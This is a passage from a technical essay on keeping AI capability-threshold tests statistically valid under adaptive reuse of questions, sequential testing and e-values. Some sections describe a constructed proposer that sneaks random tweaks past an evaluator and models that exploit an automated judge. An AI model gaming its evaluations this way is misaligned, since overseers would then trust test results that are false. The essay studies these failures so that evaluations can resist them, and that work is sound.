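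Ordinary reuse of test questions has often done less damage than the worst case would suggest. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (Allouah and Duchi, 2026) cites an analysis of more than 100 machine-learning competitions that found little evidence of severe overfitting. When researchers rebuilt image-recognition tests with new data, absolute accuracy changed, but the models' relative progress largely held. This is reassuring for a leaderboard but much less so for a fixed threshold, where the absolute score decides the outcome.

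One explanation is that researchers respond mainly to clear improvements over the best result so far. A mechanism called the Ladder enforces this by updating the published best score only when the improvement is large enough. For a fixed accuracy, the number of questions it needs grows only with the logarithm of the number of submissions, k. Allouah and Duchi show that this protection can fail when a benchmark has several criteria that users may weight differently, because many more submissions can then be the best under some weighting. Once the number of criteria is comparable to the logarithm of k, the number of questions needed grows with √k.

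They also attacked four language-model benchmarks, each with five to ten criteria. The attack submitted random rules for sending each prompt to one of two models, then used the feedback to combine the rules by majority vote. When the attacker saw the task scores of every submission that no earlier submission had beaten on every task, the best score on the reused questions differed from the held-out score by an average of 8.4 points across the benchmarks, at the 90th percentile of trials. When the attacker saw only overall averages that set a new record, the gap was 4.1 points. The attack needed between 2,048 and 32,768 submissions, so it shows that the weakness exists but not that ordinary development exploits it. Still, a developer that studies separate scores for many dangerous tasks is getting the more detailed kind of feedback, which produced the larger gap.

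### One answer per test

Restricting what the developer learns makes the problem manageable. Suppose an evaluator keeps the questions secret and reports only whether it approves each version. The developer's second version can depend on the first answer, so there are two possible second versions, four possible third versions, and so on. For T tests, the number of possible versions is

1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2ᵀ⁻¹ = 2ᵀ − 1.

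The developer will build only T of the versions in the tree. But it could in principle have written down the whole tree before the first test, including what it would do after each possible series of test results, without knowing anything about the questions. Each version is therefore independent of the questions, and an ordinary test of it is valid. If the developer divides its error budget across the whole tree, the guarantee covers whichever branch it follows.

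Dividing the 5% error budget equally among the possible versions greatly reduces power. Twenty tests give 1,048,575 possible versions, so each gets a significance level of about one in 21 million. In the running example, with a null hypothesis of 70%, the required number of passes rises from 83 to 93, and the power at a true pass rate of 85% falls from 76% to about 1%.

Feng and colleagues use this tree in their work on updates to medical software, and they recover much of the lost power by recycling the budget. The developer first gives larger shares to the branches it is most likely to follow. When a version is approved, its share passes to the tests that could come next on that branch. A developer certain that every update will be approved could put the whole budget on the first test and pass it along the line of approvals, so that each test runs at the full 5% level. The chance of approving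 any bad update on that line is still at most 5%, because a later bad update can be approved only if the first bad one was.

Two refinements use the similarity between versions. One accounts for the correlation among versions tested during a streak of rejections. For the other, the developer writes an exact plan of hypothetical updates in advance. The evaluator uses these updates only as a reference when testing the real ones, and never formally tests or approves them. The more closely the real updates resemble the planned ones, the smaller the correction. If the developer departs from its plan, the tests lose statistical power, but the error guarantee still holds.

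In their first simulation, the original model was already the best possible, so every change made it worse. A simulated developer tried 50 changes on a test set of 100 observations, continuing in any direction the evaluator approved. When each test ran at the 10% level without correction, the evaluator approved at least one inferior change in 75% of runs. All the corrected methods kept that rate within 10%. The simulation measured performance by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. By the end, the uncorrected tests indicated that AUC had risen by at least 0.02, when it had actually fallen by 0.025 on average. The developer saw only yes or no under the uncorrected rule too, so limiting feedback is not enough unless the error budget also covers the tree of possible changes.

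A second simulation measured power, using 800 observations and 15 opportunities to submit updates, most of them beneficial. The equal Bonferroni division approved two updates on average. Recycling raised this to 4.5, and the two refinements raised it to 5 and 5.5. The most powerful method ended with an AUC of 0.80, compared with 0.75 for Bonferroni. The methods ranked in the same order on intensive-care records, where the models predicted dangerously low blood pressure 30 minutes ahead, but the differences were smaller.

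### When each change is compared with the last

A series of changes that are each acceptable can make a system much worse, even if the evaluator uses new data every time. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019) studied this effect, which is called bio-creep in drug development, in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*. It arises from non-inferiority tests, which allow a new product to be slightly worse than the one it replaces. If each approved product becomes the standard for the next, the permitted losses add up.

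They simulated a diagnostic program judged on sensitivity, the share of sick patients it identifies, and specificity, the share of healthy patients it correctly clears. An update was acceptable if it was better on one measure and no more than 5 points worse on the other. Each proposal was 2.5 points worse on one measure and 1.25 points better on the other, and the developer alternated which one got worse. Over 200 rounds, a policy that compared each proposal only with the latest approved version let both measures fall from about 79% to about 72%. Policies that required a proposal to be acceptable against every previously approved version kept both at about 78%.

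A fixed capability threshold doesn't move in this way, but the baseline in a rule for deciding when to test can. Suppose the true pass rate rises by 2 points per checkpoint, and the developer orders full testing only when a checkpoint is clearly better than the one before. If both checkpoints take the same 100 tasks and their results have a correlation of 0.8, a 2-point difference is less than one standard error. The model could go from 70% to 80% in five steps without triggering a test. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy avoided this by using the last comprehensively tested model as the baseline, so small gains accumulated.

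### REUSE and its error budget

Sun and colleagues' method, REUSE, extends the tree to AI systems that repeatedly modify themselves. In each round, an automated proposer offers K modifications of the current system, and an evaluator either promotes one to replace it or rejects them all. The method aims to ensure, with probability at least 1 − a, that every promotion in the whole run is a real improvement.

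The method depends on two assumptions. First, the evaluation questions are a random sample, independent of the starting system, the development data and any randomness in the search. Second, the questions influence later proposals only through the promotion decisions, so the proposer can't see scores or results on individual questions. The proposer may otherwise use any model, data or search strategy.

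For pass-or-fail tasks, the evaluator looks only at questions where the candidate and the current system get different results. If the candidate is no better, it should pass at most half of these on average. When the two differ on M questions and the candidate passes n₊ of them, the p-value is the chance of getting at least n₊ heads in M tosses of a fair coin.

Suppose p promotions have occurred before round t. They could have fallen in C(t − 1, p) different sets of rounds, and each could have selected any of K candidates, which makes C(t − 1, p) × Kᵖ possible histories. The error budget for one comparison is

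δ = a × wₜ × vₚ / (C(t − 1, p) × Kᵖ⁺¹),

where wₜ = 1/(t(t + 1)) and vₚ = 1/((p + 1)(p + 2)). Each series of weights adds up to 1, like the shares in alpha-spending.

The proof adds the budgets of all the comparisons that could occur. Once the development data and the proposer's randomness are fixed, each history determines the current system and the next K candidates without reference to the evaluation questions. A comparison under a given history therefore errs with probability at most δ. For each t and p there are C(t − 1, p) × Kᵖ histories with K comparisons each, so their combined error probability is at most a × wₜ × vₚ. Summing over all t and p gives at most a. The comparisons actually made are among those counted, so the guarantee covers them.

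The budget shrinks quickly. With a = 5% and K = 8, a comparison in round 20 gets about 7 in a million after no promotions and about 1.5 in a trillion after three. Part of this amount goes to a lower bound on the total improvement, which the evaluator keeps secret during the search. *Certified Long-Horizon Code Agent Evolution via Validation-Gated Skill Optimization* (2026) also bounds the effect of reuse by counting the possible histories of accepted changes.

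Some increase in the evidence required for promotion seems unavoidable. Sun and colleagues construct a proposer that attaches a useless random tweak to each small but real improvement. A promotion indicates that the tweak happens to suit the evaluation questions. After collecting enough of these tweaks, the proposer combines them into a candidate that has no real advantage but passes the test. Sun and colleagues prove that, for a broad class of rules, this attack eventually succeeds unless the required evidence grows with the number of earlier promotions, about as fast as it does in REUSE.

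### The Covertype experiment

The experiment used Covertype, a dataset for predicting the type of forest on a piece of land. A small language model, Qwen2.5-7B, proposed up to eight changes per round to a program that trains a classifier. Each run lasted 200 rounds and reused an evaluation set of either 2,000 or 10,000 examples. The team ran each method with 30 random seeds and counted a promotion as false if it brought no improvement on 50,000 examples that no method had seen. The gains in the table are percentage points of accuracy on those examples.

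| Promotion rule | False promotions, 2,000 examples | Gain | False promotions, 10,000 examples | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search among the top four versions, keep any gain | 89 of 429 | 6.72 | 59 | 6.85 |
| Best candidate, if it scores higher | 75 of 390 | 7.04 | 71 | 7.19 |
| Separate test of each candidate at 5% | 4 of 193 | 6.45 | 3 | 7.23 |
| Bonferroni over 1,600 comparisons | 0 of 38 | 2.35 | 0 | 6.90 |
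| REUSE | 0 of 97 | 7.02 | 0 | 7.19 |

The share of false promotions fell from as much as 20.7% to zero, with almost no loss of real improvement. But the Bonferroni rule also made no false promotions, even though it didn't account for adaptive dependence and its proposer could see the evaluation scores. The experiment shows that keeping whatever scores higher is unreliable, even with 10,000 examples, but not that allowing for every history was necessary in practice.

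Much of REUSE's advantage over Bonferroni came from using the evaluation set sparingly. It first screened candidates on 20,000 development examples and submitted only the promising ones, which meant about four tests per run in a follow-up with ten new seeds. If one candidate is submitted each time, a fourth test after three promotions still has an error budget of 0.0125%. When the team instead tested the best candidate in every round, REUSE made fewer promotions per run than Bonferroni (1.0 versus 1.3 with 2,000 examples, and 3.3 versus 6.5 with 10,000).

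The final test still helped prevent false promotions. In ten runs with a much weaker screen, REUSE rejected all nine submitted candidates that brought no improvement and accepted 47 that did. The same procedure without the final test made six false promotions.

### How far reported gains exceed real ones

In an October 2026 study, Hu and Tang measured what happens when nobody restricts the feedback. In a preregistered experiment, they followed whole runs of up to 20 rounds in four settings, with eight seeds per setting. Two small Qwen models rewrote their own instructions for classifying questions, sorting bank customers' messages or solving school mathematics problems. The failure examples shown to the models came from a separate pool, so the size of the selection set affected only the scoring.

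With 16 reused questions, the final score exceeded accuracy on 600 held-out questions by 13 to 20 points, depending on the setting. With 256 questions, the gap was 1 to 5 points. In the running example, an error of 13 to 20 points would make a model with a true pass rate of 65% appear to cross the threshold.

The error grew more slowly than the number of rounds. With 16 questions, the average overstatement rose from about 9 points in the first round to 13.6 late in the runs. One possible reason is that when luck inflates the current version's score, later candidates face a stricter bar. This may also keep a mediocre version in place.

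The reported progress was especially misleading when the starting instruction was already good. With such an instruction and 16 questions, the reported gains for a newer model, Qwen3.5-4B, were 12.5 points on question classification and 14.1 on bank messages. Held-out accuracy fell by 2.2 points on the first task and did not change on the second.

Stricter rules for accepting a rewrite didn't make up for the small test sets. One rule used half the questions to choose a rewrite and the other half to confirm it. With 16 questions, it ended 1.6 points below simply keeping whichever version scored higher, a difference within the noise. Each half had only eight questions, and the runs reused both halves in every round, so the rewrites weren't confirmed on fresh questions. Using a standard significance test avoided some bad changes but missed most of the available improvement in question classification.

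### Applying the tree to a fixed threshold

These methods test whether a change is an improvement on an earlier version, or at least acceptable compared with it. A capability threshold instead requires testing whether a version has reached a fixed level. The tree still works, because it needs only a valid test for each version that could arise. Instead of comparing a version with the current system, the developer can use the p-value for the fixed pass rate. This change loses the advantage of pairing, because chance variation in which tasks were drawn no longer cancels out.

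Testing for a first crossing also has an advantage over a self-improvement loop, which branches at every promotion. Until the first crossing, every test has had the same result, "not crossed", so there is only one possible history. This is the case p = 0 in the formula for REUSE, where C(t − 1, p) and Kᵖ both equal 1. Twenty tests therefore involve 20 possible versions before the first crossing, rather than more than a million. The ordinary Bonferroni bar of 83 limits the chance of a false first crossing to 5%, even if the developer changes the model after every result.

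This works only if the developer learns nothing else. If the evaluator also warns when a version comes close to the bar, each earlier test has two possible answers, which brings back the full tree. If the evaluator reports exact scores, the tree becomes so large that even 100 passes out of 100 would not satisfy the correction. The table uses the same null hypothesis of 70% and a 5% budget.

| What the developer learns before the first crossing | Possible versions | Passes needed | Power at 85% |
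|---|---|---|---|
| Only that no version has crossed | 20 | 83 | 76% |
| Also, at most one warning | 210 | 86 | 46% |
| After every test, whether it was close | 1,048,575 | 93 | 1% |
| Every exact score | Over 10³⁶ | Not achievable | None |

These bars guard against the worst possible use of the feedback, and a developer that hardly reacts to scores will have far fewer false crossings than the bars allow for. But outsiders can't easily verify how a developer reacted, while they can check what the evaluator disclosed.

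The same reasoning applies to a developer that has to prove its model is below 80%. If it keeps revising the model until a version is cleared, every earlier result must have been "not cleared". For 20 attempts, the highest score that counts as safe is 67, the same as for a version selected from 20. If it instead stops relying on these questions the first time a version is not cleared, each test can use the full 5% level and a maximum score of 72. This is because the first version above the threshold would have to be wrongly cleared before any later one could be.

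After a first crossing, the developer needs either new questions or a budget for the new branches. It must also count every earlier use of the questions. If staff used detailed scores from last year's model to design this year's model, the questions were no longer independent when the new run began.

### Keeping some questions back

The simplest alternative is for the developer to use one set of questions freely during development and keep another locked until they have chosen a version. Because the locked questions had no influence on that version, an ordinary single test is valid, however many versions came before it. On 100 fresh tasks, with a null hypothesis of a 70% pass rate, 78 passes are enough to declare at the 5% level that the model has crossed the threshold. The test detects a true pass rate of 80% about 74% of the time and one of 85% about 98% of the time.

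A developer with 200 tasks could instead keep them all hidden and see only a yes-or-no result for each of 20 versions. With a Bonferroni correction, a version would need at least 159 passes, and the test would have about 61% power at a true pass rate of 80% and 99% at 85%. The two designs detect crossings about equally well, but holding back only half the tasks leaves the other 100 for studying failures and improving prompts. With the split, however, only one version gets the reliable test, so a more capable checkpoint may go unnoticed if the developer picks the wrong one. The split therefore suits a release decision better than continuous monitoring.

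Fresh questions also protect the two-stage rule from the previous section, under which a version must score 80 on the original tasks and then 80 on 100 new ones. The rule's family-wise error rate of about 0.5% assumed that earlier results had not shaped the versions. Even if adaptive reuse made every run pass the first stage, a single confirming test would limit false crossings to 1.65% for versions with a true pass rate of 70%. A developer that wants several confirming tests must either write new tasks each time or divide the allowed error rate among the tests. If the same locked set is used up to four times, and each use reveals only whether the version passed, the version must pass 81 tasks. A version with a true pass rate of 85% has an 89% chance of doing so on a given test.

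The gain from fresh questions is larger when the developer has to prove safety. A model with a true pass rate of 70% scores 72 or less on a fresh test 70% of the time, but it scores 67 or less, the limit for 20 attempts on reused questions, only 29% of the time.

Even a small set of new questions can correct a misleading record of progress. Hu and Tang scored the first instruction and the current one on 64 questions that the loop had never used. This removed the average bias in the reported gain and cut its typical error from 15.5 points to 5.7, with a tenth of the resources that the search used. The remaining error was as large as a typical gain, and they estimate that measuring a gain of a few points would take a few hundred questions.

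New questions don't correct a fault in the scoring. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* points out that a model that has learned to exploit an automated judge can do so on questions it has never seen. If a judge gives high marks to any long, confident answer, the confirming test will repeat the error unless the developer also changes the judge or has experts check a sample of the answers.

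## Sequential probability ratio tests for a single version

Every test so far has used a fixed number of tasks. But results for a single version arrive one at a time, and a developer may want to stop early if the answer looks clear, or add tasks if it doesn't. Statisticians call this optional stopping. It can save a lot of work, but with an ordinary significance test it also produces false crossings, even if the developer tests only one version.

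### Looking more than once

In 1969, Armitage, McPherson and Rowe did the classical calculations of how often repeated tests on accumulating data give a false positive. The table shows figures from *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules* (Pocock, 1978) for a trial of two equally good treatments, with tests at the 5% level at evenly spaced points.

| Number of looks | Chance of at least one false positive |
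|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 8% |
| 5 | 14% |
| 10 | 19% |
| 100 | 37% |
| 1,000 | 53% |

Five independent tests would give an error rate of 23%. Repeated looks raise the error rate less because each look includes all the data from earlier looks, which makes the results highly correlated. But the error rate still grows with every look, and with unlimited looks it reaches 100%, because random variation eventually moves the result past any fixed number of standard errors.

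A developer that has to prove a version safe faces the same problem in reverse. If it stops testing as soon as the score is low enough to clear the version, its rate of missed threshold crossings will exceed the nominal error rate.

### Planning the looks in advance

Pocock surveyed 40 cancer trials and found that 33 had examined their results along the way, while 22 of the 38 investigators who answered a question about stopping rules had none. In a group sequential design, which addresses this problem, researchers decide in advance how many times they will look and use a stricter significance level at each look than they would for a single test. Pocock's version uses the same level at every look. To keep the overall error rate at 5%, that level is 1.58% for five looks and 1.06% for ten. In one lymphoma trial with five planned looks, 53% of patients had responded to one drug combination and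 34% to the other by the last look. The p-value was about 0.04, which would have been significant in a single test but was above the 0.0158 threshold.

O'Brien and Fleming proposed a boundary that is very strict at first and relaxes as data accumulate. *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist group-sequential clinical trial designs* explains that Pocock's rule requires the same number of standard errors at every look, whereas O'Brien and Fleming's requires a number proportional to 1/√I, where I is the amount of information collected so far. With five looks, the final test uses a level of about 4%, so the early looks reduce its power only slightly. Suppose the developer in the running example tests one version against a true pass rate of 70% and looks after every 20 tasks. Pocock's rule would declare a crossing at 19 passes out of 20 at the first look, or 80 out of 100 at the last. O'Brien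 and Fleming's rule would not declare one at the first look even with 20 out of 20, but at the last look it would need only 79 out of 100, compared with 78 for a single test of 100 tasks.

Both designs assume a fixed number of evenly spaced looks. Lan and DeMets removed that requirement in 1983 with a function that sets how much of its allowed false-positive probability a trial may have used once it has collected a given share of its planned data. This is alpha-spending again, but over looks at one hypothesis instead of over many checkpoints. Researchers can then change the dates of the looks, as long as they don't do so in response to the results. *Guidance on interim analysis methods in clinical trials* (Ciolino, Kaizer and Bonner, 2023) describes a Brazilian stroke trial that planned to enrol 690 patients. At the first look, after 174 patients, the p-value of 0.004 was below the planned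 limit of 0.0125, and the trial stopped.

Trials can also stop because they are unlikely to succeed. Ciolino and colleagues point out that stopping for this reason doesn't raise the false-positive rate, but it can reduce power. If a developer is looking for evidence of danger, abandoning a test after a run of low scores can't cause a false crossing, but it can cause the developer to miss a real one.

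Pocock considered it impractical to analyse cancer trials after every patient, because outcomes could take months and the organizers were too busy to watch the data constantly. Those obstacles still apply to uplift trials with human participants, but an automated test avoids them because a computer can score each task in turn and update the evidence immediately.

### Wald's test

The sequential probability ratio test, which updates after every observation, is older than the group sequential designs. Manufacturers used it for quality control during the Second World War, and the statistician Abraham Wald published it in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* in 1945.

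The developer starts with two specific hypotheses, here a true pass rate of 70% and one of 80%. After each task, it calculates the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the results so far are at 80% than at 70%. If the version has passed k of n tasks, the ratio is

λ = (0.8/0.7)ᵏ × (0.2/0.3)ⁿ⁻ᵏ.

Adding logarithms is easier than multiplying ratios, so each pass adds ln(0.8/0.7), or 0.134, to a running total, and each failure subtracts 0.405. A failure counts for about three times as much as a pass because it distinguishes the hypotheses better. Failures are 50% more common at a true pass rate of 70% than at 80%, while passes are only 14% more common at 80% than at 70%.

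Before testing, the developer sets a lower boundary A and an upper boundary B for the ratio. If the ratio rises to B, the developer declares a crossing. If it falls to A, the developer concludes that the version hasn't crossed. Otherwise, the developer runs another task.

The boundaries follow from the error rates that the developer is willing to accept. Let α be the chance of declaring a crossing when the true pass rate is 70%, and β the chance of missing one when it is 80%. Every sequence of results that ends at the upper boundary is at least B times as probable at 80% as at 70%. Adding up the probabilities of all these sequences gives 1 − β at a true pass rate of 80% and α at 70%, so

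1 − β ≥ B × α.

The same argument for the lower boundary gives

β ≤ A × (1 − α).

Wald treated these as equalities and set B = (1 − β)/α and A = β/(1 − α). With both errors at 5%, B is 19 and A is 1/19, so the running total has boundaries at +2.94 and −2.94. The equalities are approximate because the last result usually carries the total slightly past a boundary. But the inequalities guarantee that neither error rate exceeds 5.3% and that their sum is at most 10%.

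### How many tasks the test needs

Wald also derived the average length of the test. The average total at the end equals the average change per task multiplied by the average number of tasks. At a true pass rate of 70%, the total changes by 0.7 × 0.1335 − 0.3 × 0.4055, or about −0.028, per task. The total ends near −2.94 in 95% of tests and near +2.94 in the other 5%, for an average of −2.65. Dividing this average by the change per task gives an average length of about 94 tasks. At a true pass rate of 80%, the total rises by about 0.026 per task, and the test takes about 103 tasks on average.

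A fixed-size test with the same error rates needs about 199 tasks. A test that uses 100 tasks and requires at least 76 passes would produce a false crossing about 11% of the time when the version's true pass rate is 70%, and a missed crossing about 13% of the time when it is 80%.

Wald and Wolfowitz (1948), in *Optimum Character of the Sequential Probability Ratio Test*, proved that any other test with error rates at least as low needs, on average, at least as many observations under each of the two hypotheses. The result covers only the average number of observations, and only at the two hypothesized pass rates. The table gives Wald's approximations for other pass rates. The real averages are slightly higher because the likelihood ratio overshoots the boundary when the test stops.

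| True pass rate | Chance of declaring a crossing | Average number of tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | under 1% | 36 |
| 65% | under 1% | 53 |
| 70% | 5% | 94 |
| 75% | 47% | 159 |
| 80% | 95% | 103 |
| 85% | over 99% | 56 |
| 90% | over 99% | 37 |

The developer can express the boundaries as numbers of passes. After n tasks, it declares a crossing if there are at least 0.752n + 5.46 passes and stops with no crossing if there are at most 0.752n − 5.46. After 100 tasks, it would declare a crossing with 81 or more passes and stop with no crossing with 69 or fewer. The earliest it could declare a crossing is after 23 straight passes, and the earliest it could stop with no crossing is after eight straight failures.

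The score when the test stops is a poor estimate of the true pass rate. The test can end in a crossing after 35 passes in 39 tasks, a score of 90%, or after 229 in 297, a score of 77%. In both cases, the results are at least 19 times as probable if the true pass rate is 80% as if it is 70%, and the scores differ mainly because the tests stopped at different times. If a developer publishes only the score, it could appear to have declared a crossing for a model below the threshold.

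### Testing 20 checkpoints this way

The Bonferroni correction divides a 5% budget for false crossings equally among 20 checkpoints, giving each an α of 0.25%. The upper boundary rises to ln(0.95/0.0025), or about 5.94, and the lower one barely moves, to −2.99. The increase is modest because the upper boundary depends on the logarithm of the error rate. Going from one checkpoint to 20 adds about 3 to it, and going from 20 to 400 would add another 3.

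The Bonferroni correction hardly lengthens the test for checkpoints well below the threshold. At a true pass rate of 70%, it raises the average from 94 tasks to about 105. At 80%, it doubles the average to about 213. A fixed-size test with the same error rates would need about 378 tasks for every checkpoint. For a run of 20 checkpoints at 70%, the sequential test uses about 2,100 attempts on average, instead of more than 7,500. As before, the correction is valid even if the checkpoints share tasks.

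The chance of missing a particular checkpoint at 80% remains 5%. If the developer plans to release a version because it was cleared, it also has to divide the budget for missed crossings, which puts the boundaries at about +5.99 and −5.99.

### Savings in tests of AI agents

*AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) applied Wald's test to regression testing, which checks whether a change to an AI agent has made it worse. The null hypothesis is that the agent still meets its required pass rate, and the alternative is that its pass rate has fallen by a set amount. The experiment used four models on shopping, customer support and programming tasks, with limits of 5% for false alarms and 10% for missed regressions. The sequential test needed 22 trials per check instead of the fixed-size test's 100, and cut the average cost from about 29 cents to 6 cents.

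The saving of 78% is close to a best case. Every agent passed every trial, so the running total moved by the same amount each time and the test always stopped after 22 trials. Wald's formula also gives 22 if the required pass rate is 99% and the test is set to detect a drop of 10 points. The pass rate also never fell, so the experiment doesn't show how often the test would detect a drop. With a required rate of 90%, the formula gives an average of about 54 trials whether the agent's pass rate is still 90% or has fallen to 80%. Bhardwaj gives 52 and 34 for these cases, but the second figure doesn't follow from the formula.

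*AgentAssay* can also use ordinary confidence intervals to reach a verdict of pass, fail or inconclusive. In one example with a required rate of 85%, an agent that passes 90% of its trials gets an inconclusive verdict after 50 and 100 trials, then a pass after 200. Reporting an inconclusive result is more honest than forcing a decision. But a developer that keeps adding trials and recalculating an ordinary interval until the verdict changes is testing repeatedly without a correction, which Wald's boundaries are designed to avoid.

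Bhardwaj also suggests using an earlier version's results to give the running total a head start. This saves trials if the versions perform alike. If they don't, Bhardwaj's bound allows the error rate to grow by a factor of e raised to the size of the head start. A head start of 1 could turn a 5% error rate into nearly 14%.

### Stopping when an estimate is precise enough

*Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) describes optstop, a tool the UK AI Security Institute published in August 2026. Unlike a sequential probability ratio test, optstop doesn't compare two hypotheses. It stops a test once it has measured performance precisely enough. It uses Bayesian statistics, which combine a prior distribution (what the analyst assumes before testing) with the results to give a probability distribution for the true pass rate. By default, optstop stops when the 97% credible interval, a range containing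 97% of that probability, is narrower than 5 percentage points, or when more data barely narrow it.

Pilditch tested the tool in nine settings, each with about 200 items and ten attempts per item. Stopping early would have removed 57% to 97% of the roughly 2,000 trials, and the scores differed from those of the full runs by an average of 0.6 percentage points. The average reduction was 73% for pass-or-fail scores and 95% for continuous scores, which provide more information per trial. Some of the reduction comes from repeating each item ten times in the full runs, since ten attempts at the same item usually add much less information than ten new items. Pilditch expects smaller reductions for tests that start with fewer trials.

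When the success rate is low, a short run of failures can make an estimate look precise before the first success appears. To guard against this, optstop multiplies the width of the interval by five before comparing it with the limit whenever the estimated success rate is below 1%, so the actual interval has to be narrower than 1 percentage point. In a simulation with a true success rate of 0.65%, the tool stopped after 120 trials and estimated 2.7% without this safeguard, but continued to 910 trials and estimated 0.8% with it. The simulation applied the safeguard below 10% instead of the default 1%, and none of the nine main settings had a success rate low enough to trigger it. The safeguard is probably the tool's most useful feature for testing dangerous capabilities, where a model that succeeds once in 100 attempts may matter.

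The tool guarantees a narrow interval, but it doesn't limit the rate of false or missed crossings. With a fixed prior and a correct model, the Bayesian posterior doesn't depend on why testing stopped, but the frequency of wrong decisions over many tests can depend on it. In a separate simulation, nominal 94% intervals contained the true value only about 80% of the time. Pilditch attributes the gap to limited data and warns that an interval's width doesn't guarantee its coverage.

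A narrow interval can also leave a threshold decision unresolved. An interval from 78% to 82% is narrow enough to stop the test but doesn't establish whether the version has reached 80%. If a version is far from the threshold, a much wider interval would be enough. At a true pass rate of 80%, getting a 97% confidence interval 5 points wide takes about 1,200 independent tasks, compared with about 100 for Wald's test of 70% against 80%. The larger test is worthwhile if the developer wants to publish an accurate score or track progress, but wasteful if the only question is whether to act.

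### Choosing the pass rates to compare

Wald's test requires choosing two exact pass rates, and critics can reasonably object that the choice is arbitrary. The choice greatly affects the length of the test, as these averages show for error rates of 5%.

| Pass rates compared | Tasks if the lower is true | Tasks if the higher is true |
|---|---|---|
| 70% and 85% | 37 | 43 |
| 70% and 80% | 94 | 103 |
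| 75% and 80% | 359 | 378 |
| 80% and 90% | 60 | 72 |

The chance of a false crossing at a true pass rate of 70% is at most 1/B whichever higher rate the developer picks, because the argument for the upper boundary works for any alternative. But a poor choice leads to extra tasks or missed crossings. If the developer compares 70% with 85% to save time, it will miss a version at exactly 80% about a third of the time.

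A developer can justify both pass rates by the consequences of being wrong. The higher rate should be the threshold, because that is where a missed crossing begins to matter. The lower rate should be the highest at which a false alarm would be a serious nuisance. Comparing 80% with 90% protects every version below the 80% threshold from a false crossing, but clears a version exactly at the threshold about 95% of the time. The developer has to choose both rates before seeing results, because otherwise it could pick the pair that gives the answer it wants.

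### When the true rate lies in between

At a true pass rate of about 75%, the running total has almost no tendency to rise or fall, so the test takes longest there. It still stops with probability one, as Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Sequential probability ratio test* notes. *Trial Sequential Analysis in systematic reviews with meta-analysis* therefore overstates the problem when it describes the procedure as bound to continue forever in such cases, which it suggests is why medical researchers rarely adopted Wald's test. But there is no limit on how long a particular test can last, and for some intermediate rates the average length can exceed that of a fixed-size test. In the running example, the average is 159 tasks, compared with 199 for the fixed-size test, but it would exceed the fixed size if both error rates were 0.5%.

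The simplest solution is to cap the number of tasks. With a cap of 400, under 1% of tests would still be undecided at a true pass rate of 70% or 80%, and roughly 7% at 75%. The developer needs a rule for those cases. Treating an undecided version as having crossed the threshold adds a few false crossings but no missed ones, which fits a policy that requires evidence that a version is safe. The developer still needs 400 tasks available, even though most tests will use far fewer.

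Another solution has a built-in limit on the number of tasks. Encyclopedia of Mathematics explains that Gary Lorden proposed running two one-sided tests at once, each comparing one of the original hypotheses with a value between them. In the example, one test looks for evidence against 70% in favour of 75.2%, and the other for evidence against 80% in favour of 75.2%. The developer declares a crossing if 70% is rejected first, and no crossing if 80% is rejected first. If each rejection requires a likelihood ratio of 20, both error rates are at most 5%, and the procedure always ends within about 445 tasks. If the middle value is chosen suitably, the average number of tasks the procedure needs at the least favourable pass rate is close to the minimum possible when the permitted error rates are very small.

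### Tasks that are not equally hard

The calculation assumes that the version has the same chance of passing every task, but tasks in real tests vary in difficulty. Suppose a version has a true pass rate of 70% and the first 25 tasks are so easy that it passes all of them. The total reaches the upper boundary at the 23rd task, and the developer wrongly declares that the version has crossed the threshold. If the test instead opens with eight tasks that almost no model can do, the developer concludes that even a version with a true pass rate of 85% is below the threshold.

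Random order solves this problem. When the developer draws each task at random from a large pool and allows one attempt, the chance of a pass on the next task is the average over the pool, which is the true pass rate. The difficulty of individual tasks then doesn't affect the error rates. Inspect, the framework that optstop plugs into, can shuffle tasks but doesn't by default. In Pilditch's data, savings for scores in ordered categories were 57% to 92% in the original order and 96% to 97% after shuffling.

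Random order doesn't make repeated attempts at a task independent. Suppose a developer makes five attempts at each task, with a correlation of 0.8 between them, and enters every attempt as a separate result. Each lucky draw then counts almost five times, which raises the false-crossing rate at 70% from 5% to about a third. The developer should count each task once. If tasks come in families, such as variants of one template, the developer should draw families at random and use one task from each.

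A developer that knows how difficult its tasks are can give each one its own probability of a pass under each hypothesis, instead of using an average for all of them. An easy task then moves the total less than an informative one. The error bounds still hold when results have different probabilities or depend on one another, provided that the likelihood ratio accounts for this, but the formulas for the average test length no longer apply. The bounds are then only as reliable as the difficulty estimates, which usually come from other models and may not suit a new one.

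Bhardwaj also warns that a service may return cached answers to repeated prompts or update its model partway through a test. A developer testing its own saved checkpoint can rule out model updates by keeping the weights fixed, and should turn off caching before the test starts.

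## Anytime-valid tests and e-values

Wald's test ends when the results reach one of two boundaries, but in practice testing often stops because the computing budget runs out or a release date arrives, or continues because a colleague writes 50 more tasks after an inconclusive result. An anytime-valid test keeps its error guarantee however often the developer inspects the results and whenever testing stops. Statisticians build such tests from e-values, which measure evidence as the winnings from a bet.

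### Evidence as winnings from a fair bet

Suppose a sceptic doubts the null hypothesis that a version's true pass rate is 70% or less. The sceptic starts with 1 unit of money and stakes it on each task in turn. A pass multiplies the sceptic's wealth by 8/7, and a failure multiplies it by 2/3. If the true pass rate is exactly 70%, the average multiplier is

0.7 × 8/7 + 0.3 × 2/3 = 1,

so the bet is fair. At any lower pass rate, the sceptic loses on average. A sceptic who turns 1 unit into 20 has therefore either been very lucky or been right to doubt the null hypothesis.

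The sceptic's wealth after a fixed number of tasks is an e-value, meaning a non-negative number whose expected value is at most 1 if the null hypothesis is true. Ramdas and Wang (2024) note in *Hypothesis Testing with E-values* that the name is only a few years old, although statisticians have used such quantities for most of a century. Large e-values are evidence against the null hypothesis, as small p-values are.

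A short argument known as Markov's inequality turns the limit on the expected value into a limit on errors. Let E be an e-value, and suppose the null hypothesis is true. The outcomes in which E is at least 20 contribute at least 20 × P(E ≥ 20) to its expected value. The other outcomes can't contribute less than zero, so

20 × P(E ≥ 20) ≤ expected value of E ≤ 1.

The probability that E reaches 20 is therefore at most 1/20, or 5%. For any error rate α, the same argument gives

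P(E ≥ 1/α) ≤ α.

### Why the developer can stop at any time

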